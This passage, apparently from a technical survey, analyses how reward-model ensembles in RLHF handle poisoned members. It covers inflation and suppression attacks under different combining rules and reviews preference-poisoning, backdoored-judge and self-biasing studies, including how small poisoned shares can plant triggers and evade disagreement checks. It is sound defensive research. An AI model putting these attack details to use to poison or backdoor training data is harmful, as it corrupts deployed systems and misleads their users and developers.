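Different zero points cause a more serious problem, even without an attacker. A small increase in member i's score changes the variance-penalized reward by (1 − 2λ(rᵢ − r̄))/K times that increase. With λ = 0.5, this weight is negative when the member's score is more than one point above the average. If one clean member in five scores every response three points higher than the others do, it sits 2.4 points above the average and has a weight of −0.28. The policy is then rewarded for responses that this member scores lower.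 Gaps of that size occurred among the reward models that Yan and colleagues compared. Standardizing each model's scores over a whole dataset leaves prompt-specific offsets, which Afrin and Shihab show add to the measured disagreement.

### Suppression

When the corrupted members lower their scores, the fall in the average and the penalty add up. The reward falls by

m|Δ|/K + λ · m(K − m)Δ²/K².

With K = 5, m = 1 and λ = 0.5, lowering one score by 10 points reduces the average by 2 and adds a penalty of 8, for a total drop of 10, the same as under the minimum. Lowering the score by 20 reduces the average by 4 and adds a penalty of 32, so the reward falls by 36 points, below every member's score, including the corrupted one's. The reward falls below every score whenever |Δ| exceeds K/(λm). With four of the five members corrupted, that threshold is 2.5 points.

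Hahami and colleagues point out the same flaw without considering an attacker. In their example, a strong variance penalty gives a reward below the lowest member's score, which no weighting of the members could justify. Under the milder standard-deviation rule, one member in five that lowers its score by 10 points reduces the reward by 6, and only a majority can reduce it by more than Δ, the amount by which each lowers its score.

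The attacker doesn't need to lower a score, because inflating one by 10 points reduces the reward by 6. Someone who wants a chatbot to stop giving vaccine information could corrupt one member of the ensemble so that it gives such answers extremely high scores. A developer who examined that model alone would see nothing hostile to vaccines.

Finance has a fix for this part of the problem. Investors have long scored portfolios by expected return minus a multiple of the variance. Černý, Ruf and Schweizer (2025), in *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences*, observe that this criterion "does not always prefer more to less", because an unusually good outcome increases the variance and can make a portfolio look worse. In their corrected version, the investor can set aside part of any gain before computing the score, choosing the amount that gives the best score. For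 an ensemble, this would mean trimming a member's score whenever trimming raises the combined reward. With λ = 0.5, the gain from one inflated member in five would rise to 0.125 and stay there, however large Δ became. The fix helps less against a member that scores too low. If one member in five lowers its score by 20 points, trimming each of the other four scores by 15 points reduces the drop in the reward from 36 points to 18, which is still nearly the full Δ.

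An attacker can also get around the limit on inflation by suppressing the other responses. As with the minimum, the corrupted member leaves the attacker's chosen response alone and lowers the scores of all the others. With Δ = −20, the chosen response gains a lead of 36 points, more than if the developer had trained on the corrupted model alone. Subtracting each member's typical score for the prompt stops this attack under the minimum, but not under a variance penalty. The corrupted member can raise half of the other responses by 10 points and lower the other half by 10, so that its median score doesn't move. The penalized reward then falls by 6 points for the first half and by 10 for the second. The chosen response leads all of them by at least 6 points, which with β = 2 multiplies its odds by 20 or more.

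Limiting each member's scores before combining them works better. If every score lies between 0 and 1 and the honest members agree, one corrupted member in five can lower the reward by at most 0.28 with λ = 0.5, compared with as much as 1 if the ensemble uses the minimum score.

### One formula behind the three rules

The variance penalty misbehaves for large Δ because it is an approximation. Hahami and colleagues derive the exact version from another imagined adversary, who chooses how much weight to put on each member's score. The adversary wants the weighted average to be as low as possible but pays a price of β times the KL divergence between the chosen weights and equal ones. The best choice weights each member in proportion to exp(−rᵢ/β), and the resulting reward is

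R = −β log[(1/K) Σ exp(−rᵢ/β)].

Zou and colleagues arrive at the same expression, known as an entropic value, with a parameter equal to 1/β. Between its two extremes, the mean and the minimum, R can be written as a series:

R = mean − variance/(2β) + (third central moment)/(6β²) − …

The variance penalty keeps only the first two terms, with λ = 1/(2β). This is exact when the scores are normally distributed, but a set of five scores with one inflated is far from normal. When one score is far above the rest, the third central moment (the average cubed deviation from the mean) is positive, so the missing third term would offset part of the penalty. With β = 1 and one of five members inflated by 2.5 points, the first two terms are +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel. The third is +0.25, and the full formula gives a gain of 0.20.

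The full formula also leads to a simple limit on inflation. If the honest members agree and m members add Δ, exp(R/β) grows by a factor of

K / (K − m + m · exp(−Δ/β)).

This is also the factor by which the response's odds grow under the best policy. As Δ increases, exp(−Δ/β) shrinks toward zero, so the factor approaches K/(K − m) but never reaches it. One corrupted member in five can multiply the odds by at most 1.25, two by 1.67, three by 2.5 and four by 5. The limit holds for any β, and it holds when the honest members disagree, provided the comparison is with an ensemble of only the honest members.

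With λ = 1/(2β), the variance penalty has a corresponding limit of exp(m / (2(K − m))). This limit is slightly lower when one member in five is corrupted, at 1.13, but higher when four are, at 7.4. With β = 0.01, λ would be 50, a hundred times the 0.5 that Coste and colleagues used, so the limit of 1.13 doesn't apply to their settings.

Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the policy's KL penalty and for the imagined adversary, but they note that the two could differ. If the adversary's value is β′, the limit on the odds becomes K/(K − m) raised to the power β′/β. Setting β′ to ten times β makes the rule less pessimistic, but it also raises the limit from 1.25 to about 9.3 when one member in five is corrupted.

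The entropic rule only slightly reduces the effect of suppression. When m members lower their scores by a large amount |Δ|, the reward falls by about |Δ| − β log(K/m). If one member in five is affected and β = 1, the reward falls by about 1.6 points less than that member's score, however large the attack is. Lowering the score by 10 reduces the reward by 8.4, and lowering it by 20 reduces it by 18.4. Still, the entropic penalty doesn't grow quadratically as the variance penalty does, and R never falls below the lowest score.

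The table compares the rules when one of five ensemble members is corrupted and the other four agree. It uses corresponding values of λ = 0.5 for the variance penalty and β = 1 for the entropic rule.

| Rule | Δ = +1.25 | Δ = +10 | Δ = −10 | Δ = −20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +0.25 | +2 | −2 | −4 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | −10 | −20 |
| Mean minus λ × variance | +0.125 | −6 | −10 | −36 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −0.25 | −2 | −6 | −12 |
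| Entropic | +0.15 | +0.22 | −8.4 | −18.4 |

In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) trained language models with the entropic rule, which they call SoftMin, and compared it with an explicit variance penalty. Their rewards came from separate criteria for a good answer, such as the items on a medical grading rubric, and they standardized each reward within a group of responses. They ran every setting five times and tested the final models on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 0.154 with SoftMin and 0.023 with the variance penalty. The 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher with the penalty, 0.160 to 0.152, while the 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.217 with SoftMin and 0.153 with the penalty. Scores at the two larger sizes varied considerably between runs, so only the difference at 3 billion is clear.

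Montero and colleagues also corrupted one criterion by flipping its yes-or-no judgments at random half of the time. Both SoftMin and the minimum give more weight to whichever criterion scores lowest, and random judgments often come out lowest. The corrupted criterion's weight rose to 1.19 times an equal share under SoftMin and to 2.10 times under the minimum, though the corruption had no detectable effect on final performance. They acknowledge that they tested random errors and not errors tied to some feature of the response. An attacker would plant errors tied to a feature, because a policy can learn to produce that feature.

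### Estimating variance from a few members

Five scores are too few to estimate a variance precisely. Hahami and colleagues give the typical relative error as √(2/(K − 1)), which is about 100% for three members, 71% for five and 47% for ten. An error of 10% would take about 200 members. The formula assumes that the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty over the full expression for small ensembles, because the later terms in the series are even harder to estimate from a few scores.

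This error makes the penalty noisy, but it doesn't affect the limits on the attacker's gain, which apply to whatever scores the members give. If the true variance for a response is 1, an error of 71% with λ = 0.5 moves the reward by about 0.35 points. That is nearly three times the most an attacker could gain by inflating one of the five members' scores when the other four agree. A policy that searches for high rewards will also find responses on which the five members agree by chance.

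Hahami and colleagues estimate the variance by dividing by K − 1 instead of K, the usual correction for a small sample. With five members, this makes the penalty 25% larger for the same λ and reduces the largest gain that one corrupted member can produce from 0.125 to 0.1.

Noise of this size also helps an attacker hide. If one member in five is poisoned and would otherwise have scored at the honest average, the inflation that gains the attacker the most, 1.25 points, adds only 0.25 to the variance. A developer watching for unusual disagreement would be unlikely to notice that increase when honest members already disagree with a variance of about 1.

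## What experiments with reward ensembles have measured

Researchers have tested the mean, the minimum and the disagreement penalty almost entirely against accidental errors in reward models. An ensemble usually beat a single reward model, but policies still learned to exploit errors that the members shared. No published experiment appears to have trained a policy on an ensemble in which an attacker had corrupted only some of the members. The evidence on that case comes from related work on merged models, poisoned judges and training shared among many participants.

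### Tests with a known true reward

Measuring overoptimization requires knowing how good each response is, but human ratings are slow and expensive. Coste and colleagues instead treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth, a method that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had introduced. Their 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled a pair of responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and five smaller reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each, learned from those labels. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy then optimized the small models' combined score while the gold model measured the real change in quality.

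With best-of-n sampling and correct labels, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. When Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels, the improvement reached about 75%. With these noisy labels, selecting by the mean led to overoptimization, and beyond some point a larger n produced worse responses. Selecting by the minimum or the variance penalty caused no such decline, even at n = 12,500.

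Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) stopped it without noticeably reducing quality. A policy trained on a single reward model needed β = 0.2 to be as stable, and a penalty that large limited its quality.

A lower β helps against accidental errors, but it makes the policy more sensitive to a planted one. In the earlier example with Δ = 1.25, λ = 0.5 and one corrupted member in five, β = 0.01 gave an odds factor of about 270,000. With the same Δ but β = 0.2, a corrupted model used alone gives exp(6.25), or about 520. A developer who adopts an ensemble and then relaxes the KL penalty, as these results support, could be more vulnerable to this attack than with one corrupted model and a strong penalty.

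The members' disagreement during PPO is consistent with the gold scores. Disagreement grew much faster under the mean than under the variance penalty. Even on correct labels, it almost tripled under the mean, though it started much lower. So under the mean, the policy was moving toward responses that some members overrated and others did not.

All five members were trained on the same flipped labels, so in one sense all of them were corrupted. The ensemble still helped because the flips did not consistently favor one kind of response.

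### Human preferences and habits the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion with real preference data. For each of three tasks and each model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning five base models five times each. The base models had been pretrained from scratch with different random seeds, so they could compare ensembles whose members came from five pretraining runs with ensembles whose members differed only in the fine-tuning seed.

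One test used the largest of the compared reward models to select summaries of Reddit posts by best-of-n sampling, and an even larger reward model to score the results. When the members' scores were averaged, the ensemble from five pretraining runs beat the starting policy on 90% of prompts, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble from a single run and an average of 85.3% for single reward models.

The 25 reward models performed almost identically on ordinary test data, and in summarization the standard deviation of their accuracy was less than one percentage point. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave the highest score to different responses more than half the time. This makes it harder for a developer to spot a corrupted model by its disagreement with the rest of the ensemble, because clean models also disagree with each other.

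The differences among combining rules were small. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse, although cautious rules did slightly better with the smaller summarization models. More recent results also suggest that the mean works better than the minimum. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) used four-member ensembles as baselines for a method that merges several specialized parts of a network into one reward model. Policies trained with the best version of that method won 28.3% of comparisons against the minimum's policy and lost 11.5%, with the rest tied. Against the mean's policy, they won 22.0% and lost 17.6%. Their results against the variance penalty's policy were between these two.

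Ordinary performance therefore gives developers a reason to choose the mean, the rule that puts no limit on what a corrupted member can add.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found overoptimization that no ensemble removed. In the helpfulness preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning on the mean reward of a five-member ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Three policies, each trained on a single member, produced lists about as often, so averaging hardly reduced the tendency. The summarization policy roughly doubled the length of its summaries and copied longer passages from the source. The policy trained to write factually consistent summaries made them shorter and left out numbers.

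The proposed explanation is that ensemble members disagree usefully near their training data but can all err in the same direction far from it. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy there. Nobody planted the bias toward lists, but a corruption that every member had learned would reach the policy in the same way.

The experiments measured less decline when the evaluator was a large reward model trained on the same preference data than when it was PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those data. This gap could be much larger with poisoned data, because an evaluator trained on the attacker's labels may score the planted behavior as an improvement.

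Using ensemble members from different developers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a small Qwen model on grade-school mathematics without showing it the correct answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed with further training while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to use stock phrases and repeated answers, which made the evaluator more likely to answer "Yes".

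Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but the same late collapse followed. A single exploitable evaluator is unlikely to explain the collapse, because a log-probability can't exceed zero. An evaluator that starts at a probability of 50% can therefore raise its own reward by at most 0.69 and the average of the four by at most 0.17. Rentschler and Roberts report that the policy settled on templates to which most of the evaluators gave high rewards.

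A few trusted answers helped more than the extra evaluators. When the single evaluator had the true answer for 1% of the prompts, the collapse largely disappeared, and when it had the true answer for 10%, accuracy stayed stable. This approach suits an error that the policy exploits on nearly every prompt. A backdoor that appears on only a few prompts could easily be absent from the 1% that have trusted answers.

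### Why random label errors are a weak test of poisoning

Flipping preference labels at random makes a reward model less certain but doesn't reverse its preferences, as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. Suppose that in 95% of comparisons, people prefer an ordinary answer to one that advertises a product. If 25% of the labels flip at random, the ordinary answer still wins 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 5% = 72.5% of the recorded comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, its lead in reward shrinks from about 2.9 to about 1.0.

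A poisoner flips labels in one direction. If 200 of Coste and colleagues' 46,000 pairs compared an ordinary answer with an advertisement, flipping all 200 would change 0.4% of the dataset and put the advertisement ahead by 2.9 points, a Δ of nearly 6. Random noise at 25% would corrupt 11,500 labels without reversing that preference. *SAFER* (2025) reports in its review of earlier work that Wu and colleagues' preference-poisoning attacks could manipulate models by flipping only 0.3% of the labels.

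Random errors partly cancel across members because each member fits them a little differently, but members trained on the poisoned pairs all learn the same simple pattern.

The choice of which pairs to flip matters even when the flips promote no particular product or topic. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models after flipping 30% of the labels in a public dataset of human preferences. One version flipped the pairs with the clearest preferences, and another flipped the closest calls. With the smaller of two model types, preferences flipped on 23% of pairs in the first version and 40% in the second. Flipping half of all labels at random flipped preferences on 44% of pairs.

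Much of the damage from flipped labels did not show up in ordinary accuracy. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses halved when 16% of the labels were flipped, or about 33% for a larger model. With half of the labels flipped, which makes them pure noise, the scores followed response length more closely than before. Every member of an ensemble could share this bias, in which case averaging wouldn't remove it.

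A defense that works against one kind of error can fail against another at the same error rate. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) tested a method for combining a judge's verdicts on many grading criteria into one reward. It corrupted verdicts at a rate of 20% and measured how well the method preserved the training signal that clean verdicts would give. The method did better in all 19 comparisons when the errors went in both directions and affected only 30% of the criteria. It did worse in all 19 when the judge instead became too lenient toward responses of a certain length. When two-way errors affected every criterion, it did worse in 17 and better in none.

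The policy being trained also affects the outcome. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), the training reward treated a common wrong answer as correct on a randomly chosen share of reasoning problems. Qwen models still improved on new problems even when almost all of the training problems had wrong answers marked as correct. Llama models earned high rewards but did worse on new problems. A test with only one policy model could therefore make a reward look much safer than it is.

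Adding clean examples does not reliably weaken poisoned ones. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples can fail to plant a backdoor when a model trains on it alone, yet plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples that share its task and format. The clean examples teach the model to limit the bad behavior to inputs with the trigger. An ensemble dilutes scores instead of training data. In a five-member ensemble, four clean members can reduce the weight of the corrupted member's score, but adding their training data to the corrupted member's could make its bad behavior depend more sharply on the trigger.

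### Averaging weights instead of scores

Another way to combine reward models is to average their weights, which yields a single model that takes no more compute to run than one member. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) did this in *WARM* with summarization reward models that started from the same pretrained model. A policy trained on the merged model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained on a single reward model.

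They also swapped 25% of the training labels at random, trained two reward models on the result, and compared averaging the models' scores with averaging their weights. Score averaging reproduced more of the wrong labels. Weight averaging was also slightly more accurate on summaries unlike those in the training data, and it led to better results in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. To limit computation, they tested score averaging with only two models, but they averaged the weights of up to ten.

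A simplified model of a two-layer network explains why averaging the members' weights suppresses rarely learned features more than averaging their scores does. The first layer detects features of the text, and the second sets how much each feature counts toward the score. If a fraction p of the members have learned a feature, averaging their scores multiplies its effect by p. Averaging their weights shrinks the feature in both layers, which multiplies its effect by p². With L layers, the factor would be p to the power L.

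By the same reasoning, if m of K members are corrupted, a merged model would pass on (m/K)²Δ, while averaging the members' scores would pass on mΔ/K. With one corrupted member in five and Δ = 10, the shift would be 0.4 points instead of 2. If every member has learned the corruption, p = 1 and both methods pass on all of it. Ramé and colleagues present this as an advantage because features that every run learns are usually the useful ones, but every run can also learn poison from shared data.

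Averaging weights has two other weaknesses as a defense. The members must share a pretrained model, so they can't differ in pretraining, which was the kind of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. An attacker who supplies a finished model can also exaggerate the changes to its weights to make up for the dilution from averaging, much as a corrupted member can exaggerate its scores.

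Direct evidence on planted backdoors comes from text classifiers. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to label movie reviews as positive or negative and gave each one a different backdoor by poisoning 20% of its training data. Each backdoor was meant to make the classifier label a positive review as negative when the review contained a trigger. The table shows how often each backdoor worked, in percent. The last column shows how often a clean classifier made the same mistake.

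| Trigger | Backdoored model | Merged with one clean model | Five backdoored models merged | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 8.6 |
| Added sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 16.8 |
| Swapped synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 21.5 |
| Words linked to one label | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 41.4 |

Merging five models, each with a different backdoor, worked better than merging one backdoored model with a clean one. The share of models carrying a given backdoor, one in five rather than one in two, mattered more than whether any model was entirely clean. This advantage would disappear if an attacker planted the same trigger in several of the five.

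The result probably overstates how well merging would protect a reward model. A classifier's backdoor fails once its effect is too weak to change the label, but a policy responds to any effect that remains. Suppose a trigger adds 10 points to the wrong label's score, and the correct label would otherwise lead by 3 points. Cutting the 10 points to 2 restores the correct label, and the measured success rate drops to zero. In a reward model, the same 2 points would multiply the odds of the triggered response by exp(20), or nearly 500 million, at β = 0.1.

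In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned something closer to a reward model, a language model that grades responses from 1 to 5. They inserted a rare word into 10% of the training examples and gave those examples the top grade. The average grade for responses containing the word rose from 1.5 to 4.9, and the share with the top grade rose from 0% to 93.8%. Poisoning only 1% of the examples raised the average from 1.4 to 4.6.

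Tong and colleagues then averaged the grader's weights with those of a second judge, which they had also poisoned. The share of top grades fell back to 0% and the average grade to 1.6. This is surprising, because Ramé and colleagues' analysis suggests that a feature both models have learned should survive. A possible reason is that one judge graded single responses and the other picked the better of two, so the planted behavior may have taken a different form in each. Little can therefore be inferred from this result about reward models that learned the same task from the same poisoned comparisons. Averaging the grades of two such models wouldn't help, since two grades of 4.9 average to 4.9. Tong and colleagues also didn't train a policy on the merged judge.

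### Corrupting a minority of participants

Some experiments corrupt a minority of members during training, but the members are participants who jointly train one language model. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy on private data and sends the changes to a server, which combines them. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes malicious participants who teach their copies to refuse questions about a chosen topic, a form of suppression. In tests with ten participants, the combined model refused more often as the malicious share grew, up to 20%.

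Aggregation rules designed to resist a malicious minority didn't reliably help in *Safe-FedLLM* (2026), where three of ten participants were malicious. A trimmed mean, which drops extreme values before averaging, left the model's safety scores about the same as plain averaging or slightly lower. A rule based on Blanchard and colleagues' work raised two of the safety scores on one mixture of data and lowered the same two on another.

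Sampling may be part of the reason. The server used three randomly chosen participants in each round, and because three of the ten participants were malicious, a majority of the sample would be malicious about 18% of the time. Similarly, if a developer saves computing time by scoring each batch with a few randomly chosen ensemble members, a corrupted minority of the ensemble could sometimes produce the majority of a batch's scores.

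Attackers can also corrupt the responses instead of the reward models. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studies reinforcement learning in which several participants contribute responses to a common pool. In its calculations, poisoned responses strongly affected training even when they made up a small share of each group.

Panels of language-model judges resemble reward ensembles more closely. *RoPoLL* (2026) notes that an influential early panel averaged its judges' scores with no analysis of robustness, and argues for the geometric median, which tolerates corruption of fewer than half the judges. For a single score, the geometric median is the ordinary median. With honest scores of 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9, an attacker who controls one member can move the median by at most 0.1, however large Δ is. The mean has no such limit, and the minimum limits only how far an attacker can raise the score.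 Eisenstein and colleagues included the median in their reinforcement-learning experiments, where it worked well for ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs, but they did not test it against an attacker.

An experimenter could run the missing experiment with only one change to Coste and colleagues' setup, which is to poison one member's labels and leave the other four members' data alone. The gold score would measure the result poorly, because advertising a product in one answer out of a hundred would barely lower a policy's average score. The experimenter would have to count the planted behavior directly, at several values of Δ and β, for both inflation and suppression.

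Such a test would also show how closely real training follows the formulas for the best policy. PPO can reinforce only responses that the policy writes during training. If the policy never produces the attacker's phrase, even an enormous Δ has no effect. But a response the policy already writes sometimes could become common quickly with only a modest Δ.

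## When every reward model learned from the same poisoned data

Developers usually train every member of an ensemble on the full set of preference comparisons, so a poisoned comparison reaches all K members and m = K. In that case the mean, the minimum and the disagreement penalty all pass the full Δ on to the policy, and adding more members doesn't help.

### Why the combining rules stop working

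When every member adds the same Δ to a response's score, the average, the median, the lowest score and the entropic rule's score all rise by Δ, and the members' disagreement doesn't change. The same holds for suppression.

Restricting each member's score to between 0 and 1 still limits the damage, but only as much as it would for one model, because a corruption shared by every member can move the average by up to a full point.

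Real members would not all learn exactly the same Δ. If member i learns a shift of Δᵢ and the members agreed beforehand, the variance-penalized reward rises by

Δ̄ − λ · Var(Δᵢ),

where Δ̄ is the average shift. With shifts of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 and λ = 0.5, the mean rises by 10, the penalized reward by 9 and the minimum by 8. The penalty acts only on the differences between the members' errors, which are small when all the members have learned the same pattern.

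A result about label flipping helps explain why a different random seed changes so little. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) mainly study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They note that a similar result holds for a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Let d be the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's features, and let g be the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. The correct label contributes −σ(−g) · d to the gradient of the training loss, and the flipped label contributes σ(g) · d. Since σ(g) + σ(−g) = 1, flipping the label changes the gradient by exactly d, whatever the value of g.

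That change doesn't depend on the model's current weights, so it is the same for members with different starting values. Neural reward models also adjust their features during training, so their members can diverge somewhat. Training members on separate data makes a much larger difference. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), one attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% against an ensemble of 20 models, each trained on its own shard of the data.

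### How much poisoned data an attack needs

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest annotator who wants a chatbot to comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt contains a trigger. They poisoned between 0.5% and 10% of a public set of harmlessness comparisons and trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on it. The table shows how often the smaller model gave a higher score to the response people had preferred.

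| Poisoned share | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

About 212 poisoned comparisons, or 0.5% of the dataset, were enough to make the reward model usually favor the harmful response when the trigger was present, and accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't fall. A developer who tested each member of an ensemble on clean data would therefore find nothing wrong. Comparing the members wouldn't reveal the poisoning either if all had learned the same response to the trigger.

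Getting the behavior into the policy took about ten times as much poison. After PPO, the policy had a general backdoor only when at least 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, though 3% was enough when PPO ran for two passes over the data instead of one, or when the attacker targeted a single topic. Rando and Tramèr suggest that more poison helps because it makes the reward model more confident in its wrong preference (a larger Δ) and because it puts more prompts with the trigger into PPO, which reused the prompts from the preference data. An ensemble trained on the same comparisons changes neither effect.

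An attacker who only wants one particular response to win can succeed with less poisoned data. Wu and colleagues flipped 0.3% of the labels in a dataset of about 30,000 comparisons, or roughly 90 labels. A 7-billion-parameter reward model then ranked the target response above all the responses they compared it with, although a clean model had given it the lowest score in the dataset. They also trained policies to give a randomly chosen target response. The policies gave it less than 1% of the time without an attack, 93% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped, and 99% of the time with 5% flipped.

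These figures probably overstate the danger for more varied data. Many responses in that dataset are near duplicates, so an attacker can flip the labels on many copies of the target. Wu and colleagues also ran the language-model experiment only once. In three simulated robot tasks, which they repeated five times, flipping 10% of the labels gave success rates of about 50% to 90%.

Both studies attacked older models, but later work has found the same weakness in newer models and with other attack goals. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used flipped rankings to make a policy write longer answers without reducing its measured safety. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used poisoned preferences to train 21 language models, mostly with DPO, to mention a chosen company, politician or political topic after a trigger.

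In *PoisonBench*, the logarithm of how often a model mentioned the target rose roughly linearly with the poisoned share. For Llama-3-8B and one company name, the fitted line implies that each extra percentage point of poison multiplied the frequency by about 4.2. Such lines are only a rough guide. For Qwen-1.5-14B and the same company, the line gives a frequency of about 6.5% at a poisoned share of 3%, but the main experiment measured nearly 65%. Still, a relationship of this kind means that a smaller poisoned share has a smaller effect, but no share is small enough to be harmless.

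More recent attacks have survived PPO with less poisoned data than Rando and Tramèr needed. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) poisoned 1% of the comparisons and used PPO to train two models, with 2 and 3 billion parameters. When a violent request included the trigger, the models gave harmful answers 60% to 63% of the time, compared with about 22% on normal inputs. Poisoning 10% raised the success rate to between 68% and 75%. The attack covered only violent requests, so it is closer to the single-topic attack that worked at 3% in 2023, though the two papers measured harm differently. In a separate test with DPO, weight averaging was the strongest of six defenses, but it lowered the success rate only from 79.5% to 53.7%.

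The choice of poisoned examples can matter as much as their number. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B with a fixed number of poisoned examples and varied only which ones were chosen from a common pool. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Rando and Tramèr poisoned randomly chosen comparisons in most of their tests, so an attacker who chose them carefully might need less than their 5%.

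Theoretical results suggest that, at least for some goals, an attacker needs more poisoned labels as the dataset grows. For a simple class of policies, Yang and colleagues prove that moving a DPO policy exactly to a chosen target takes at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flipped labels, where g† is the gradient of the clean training loss at the target. That gradient is a sum over all the comparisons, so it usually grows with the dataset. They also cite an earlier proof that an attacker who adds new comparisons must add them in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

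### When the policy biases its own training data

Shared preference data can be corrupted even when annotators are honest, because developers often collect comparisons between responses that the policy wrote. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, deliberately trained a 7-billion-parameter model to exploit this. When a prompt contained a certain common phrase, about half of the model's answers were good and mentioned "AI", while the other half were poor and didn't. GPT-4.1, acting as the annotator, then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness.

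Between two otherwise similar answers, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79% of the time. But the data was still heavily biased toward it, because the good answers contained the keyword. In 41% of the pairs only the preferred answer contained it, and in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. Human annotators showed the same pattern, at 36% and 1.3%.

A reward model trained on these pairs gave answers with the keyword an average score of 5.84 and similar answers without it 5.23, a Δ of about 0.6. Other reward models trained on the same pairs would probably learn a similar Δ. With β = 0.1, a Δ of this size multiplies the odds of an answer by about 450. After PPO, 100% of the policy's answers contained the keyword, up from 19%.

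Averaging the weights of several reward models didn't prevent this. The keyword rate rose faster with weight averaging and reached 100%, while two other kinds of reward model designed to resist exploitation held it to 59% and 67%. But the policies trained on those two also improved less, winning 64% and 70% of comparisons with the starting policy, compared with more than 90% for the policy trained on the weight-averaged model.

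Reward models from other developers didn't prevent it either. Hahm and colleagues tested four public reward models, and all four scored answers without the keyword higher when the content was otherwise similar. Best-of-n sampling still chose more answers with the keyword as n grew, because those answers were better. An ensemble of these four models would have had no corrupted member, and its members would have agreed because of the real difference in quality. The effect disappeared only when answers with and without the keyword were about equally good.

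The biased data had a weaker effect by itself. Hahm and colleagues used reward models that had learned from the biased pairs to train two ordinary models, whose good answers were no more likely than their bad ones to contain the keyword. The keyword rate rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. The researchers had deliberately built the link between quality and an unwanted trait, and they leave open whether one would arise in ordinary training.

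### Common error and individual error

Afrin and Shihab provide a general way to describe what an ensemble can and can't correct. Leaving aside constants that depend only on the prompt, write member i's score for a response as

rᵢ = q + c + uᵢ,

where q is the true quality, c is the error common to all members, and uᵢ is that member's individual error. If these errors are independent of one another and average zero, the error in the mean score has a variance of

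Var(c) + Var(u)/K,

and the expected variance among the members' scores is

((K − 1)/K) · Var(u).

Adding members shrinks Var(u)/K, the variance from individual errors, but doesn't change Var(c), the variance from shared errors. Disagreement depends only on u, so it measures only the errors that averaging already reduces. It misses a corruption that every member has learned, because that corruption is part of c. Averaging can even make a planted preference more consistent, because it removes individual noise that would sometimes have hidden it.

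No analysis of the members' scores alone can reveal the common error. If any quantity h that varies between responses is added to q and subtracted from c, every score stays the same. For example, suppose all five members score answers that recommend a certain product three points higher than similar answers that don't. The three points belong to q if people really value the recommendation that much, but to c if poisoned labels taught all five members to overrate it. The developer needs outside evidence to tell which, such as trusted ratings or a program that checks answers.

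If the developer estimates true quality with one noisy outside judge, that judge's errors look exactly like an error shared by every ensemble member. Afrin and Shihab show that two judges can solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors. A judge trained on the same poisoned data would instead hide the planted error. Its scores would contain that error too, so subtracting them from the members' scores would cancel it.

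The balance between the two kinds of error determines the effective number of members:

K_eff = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ),

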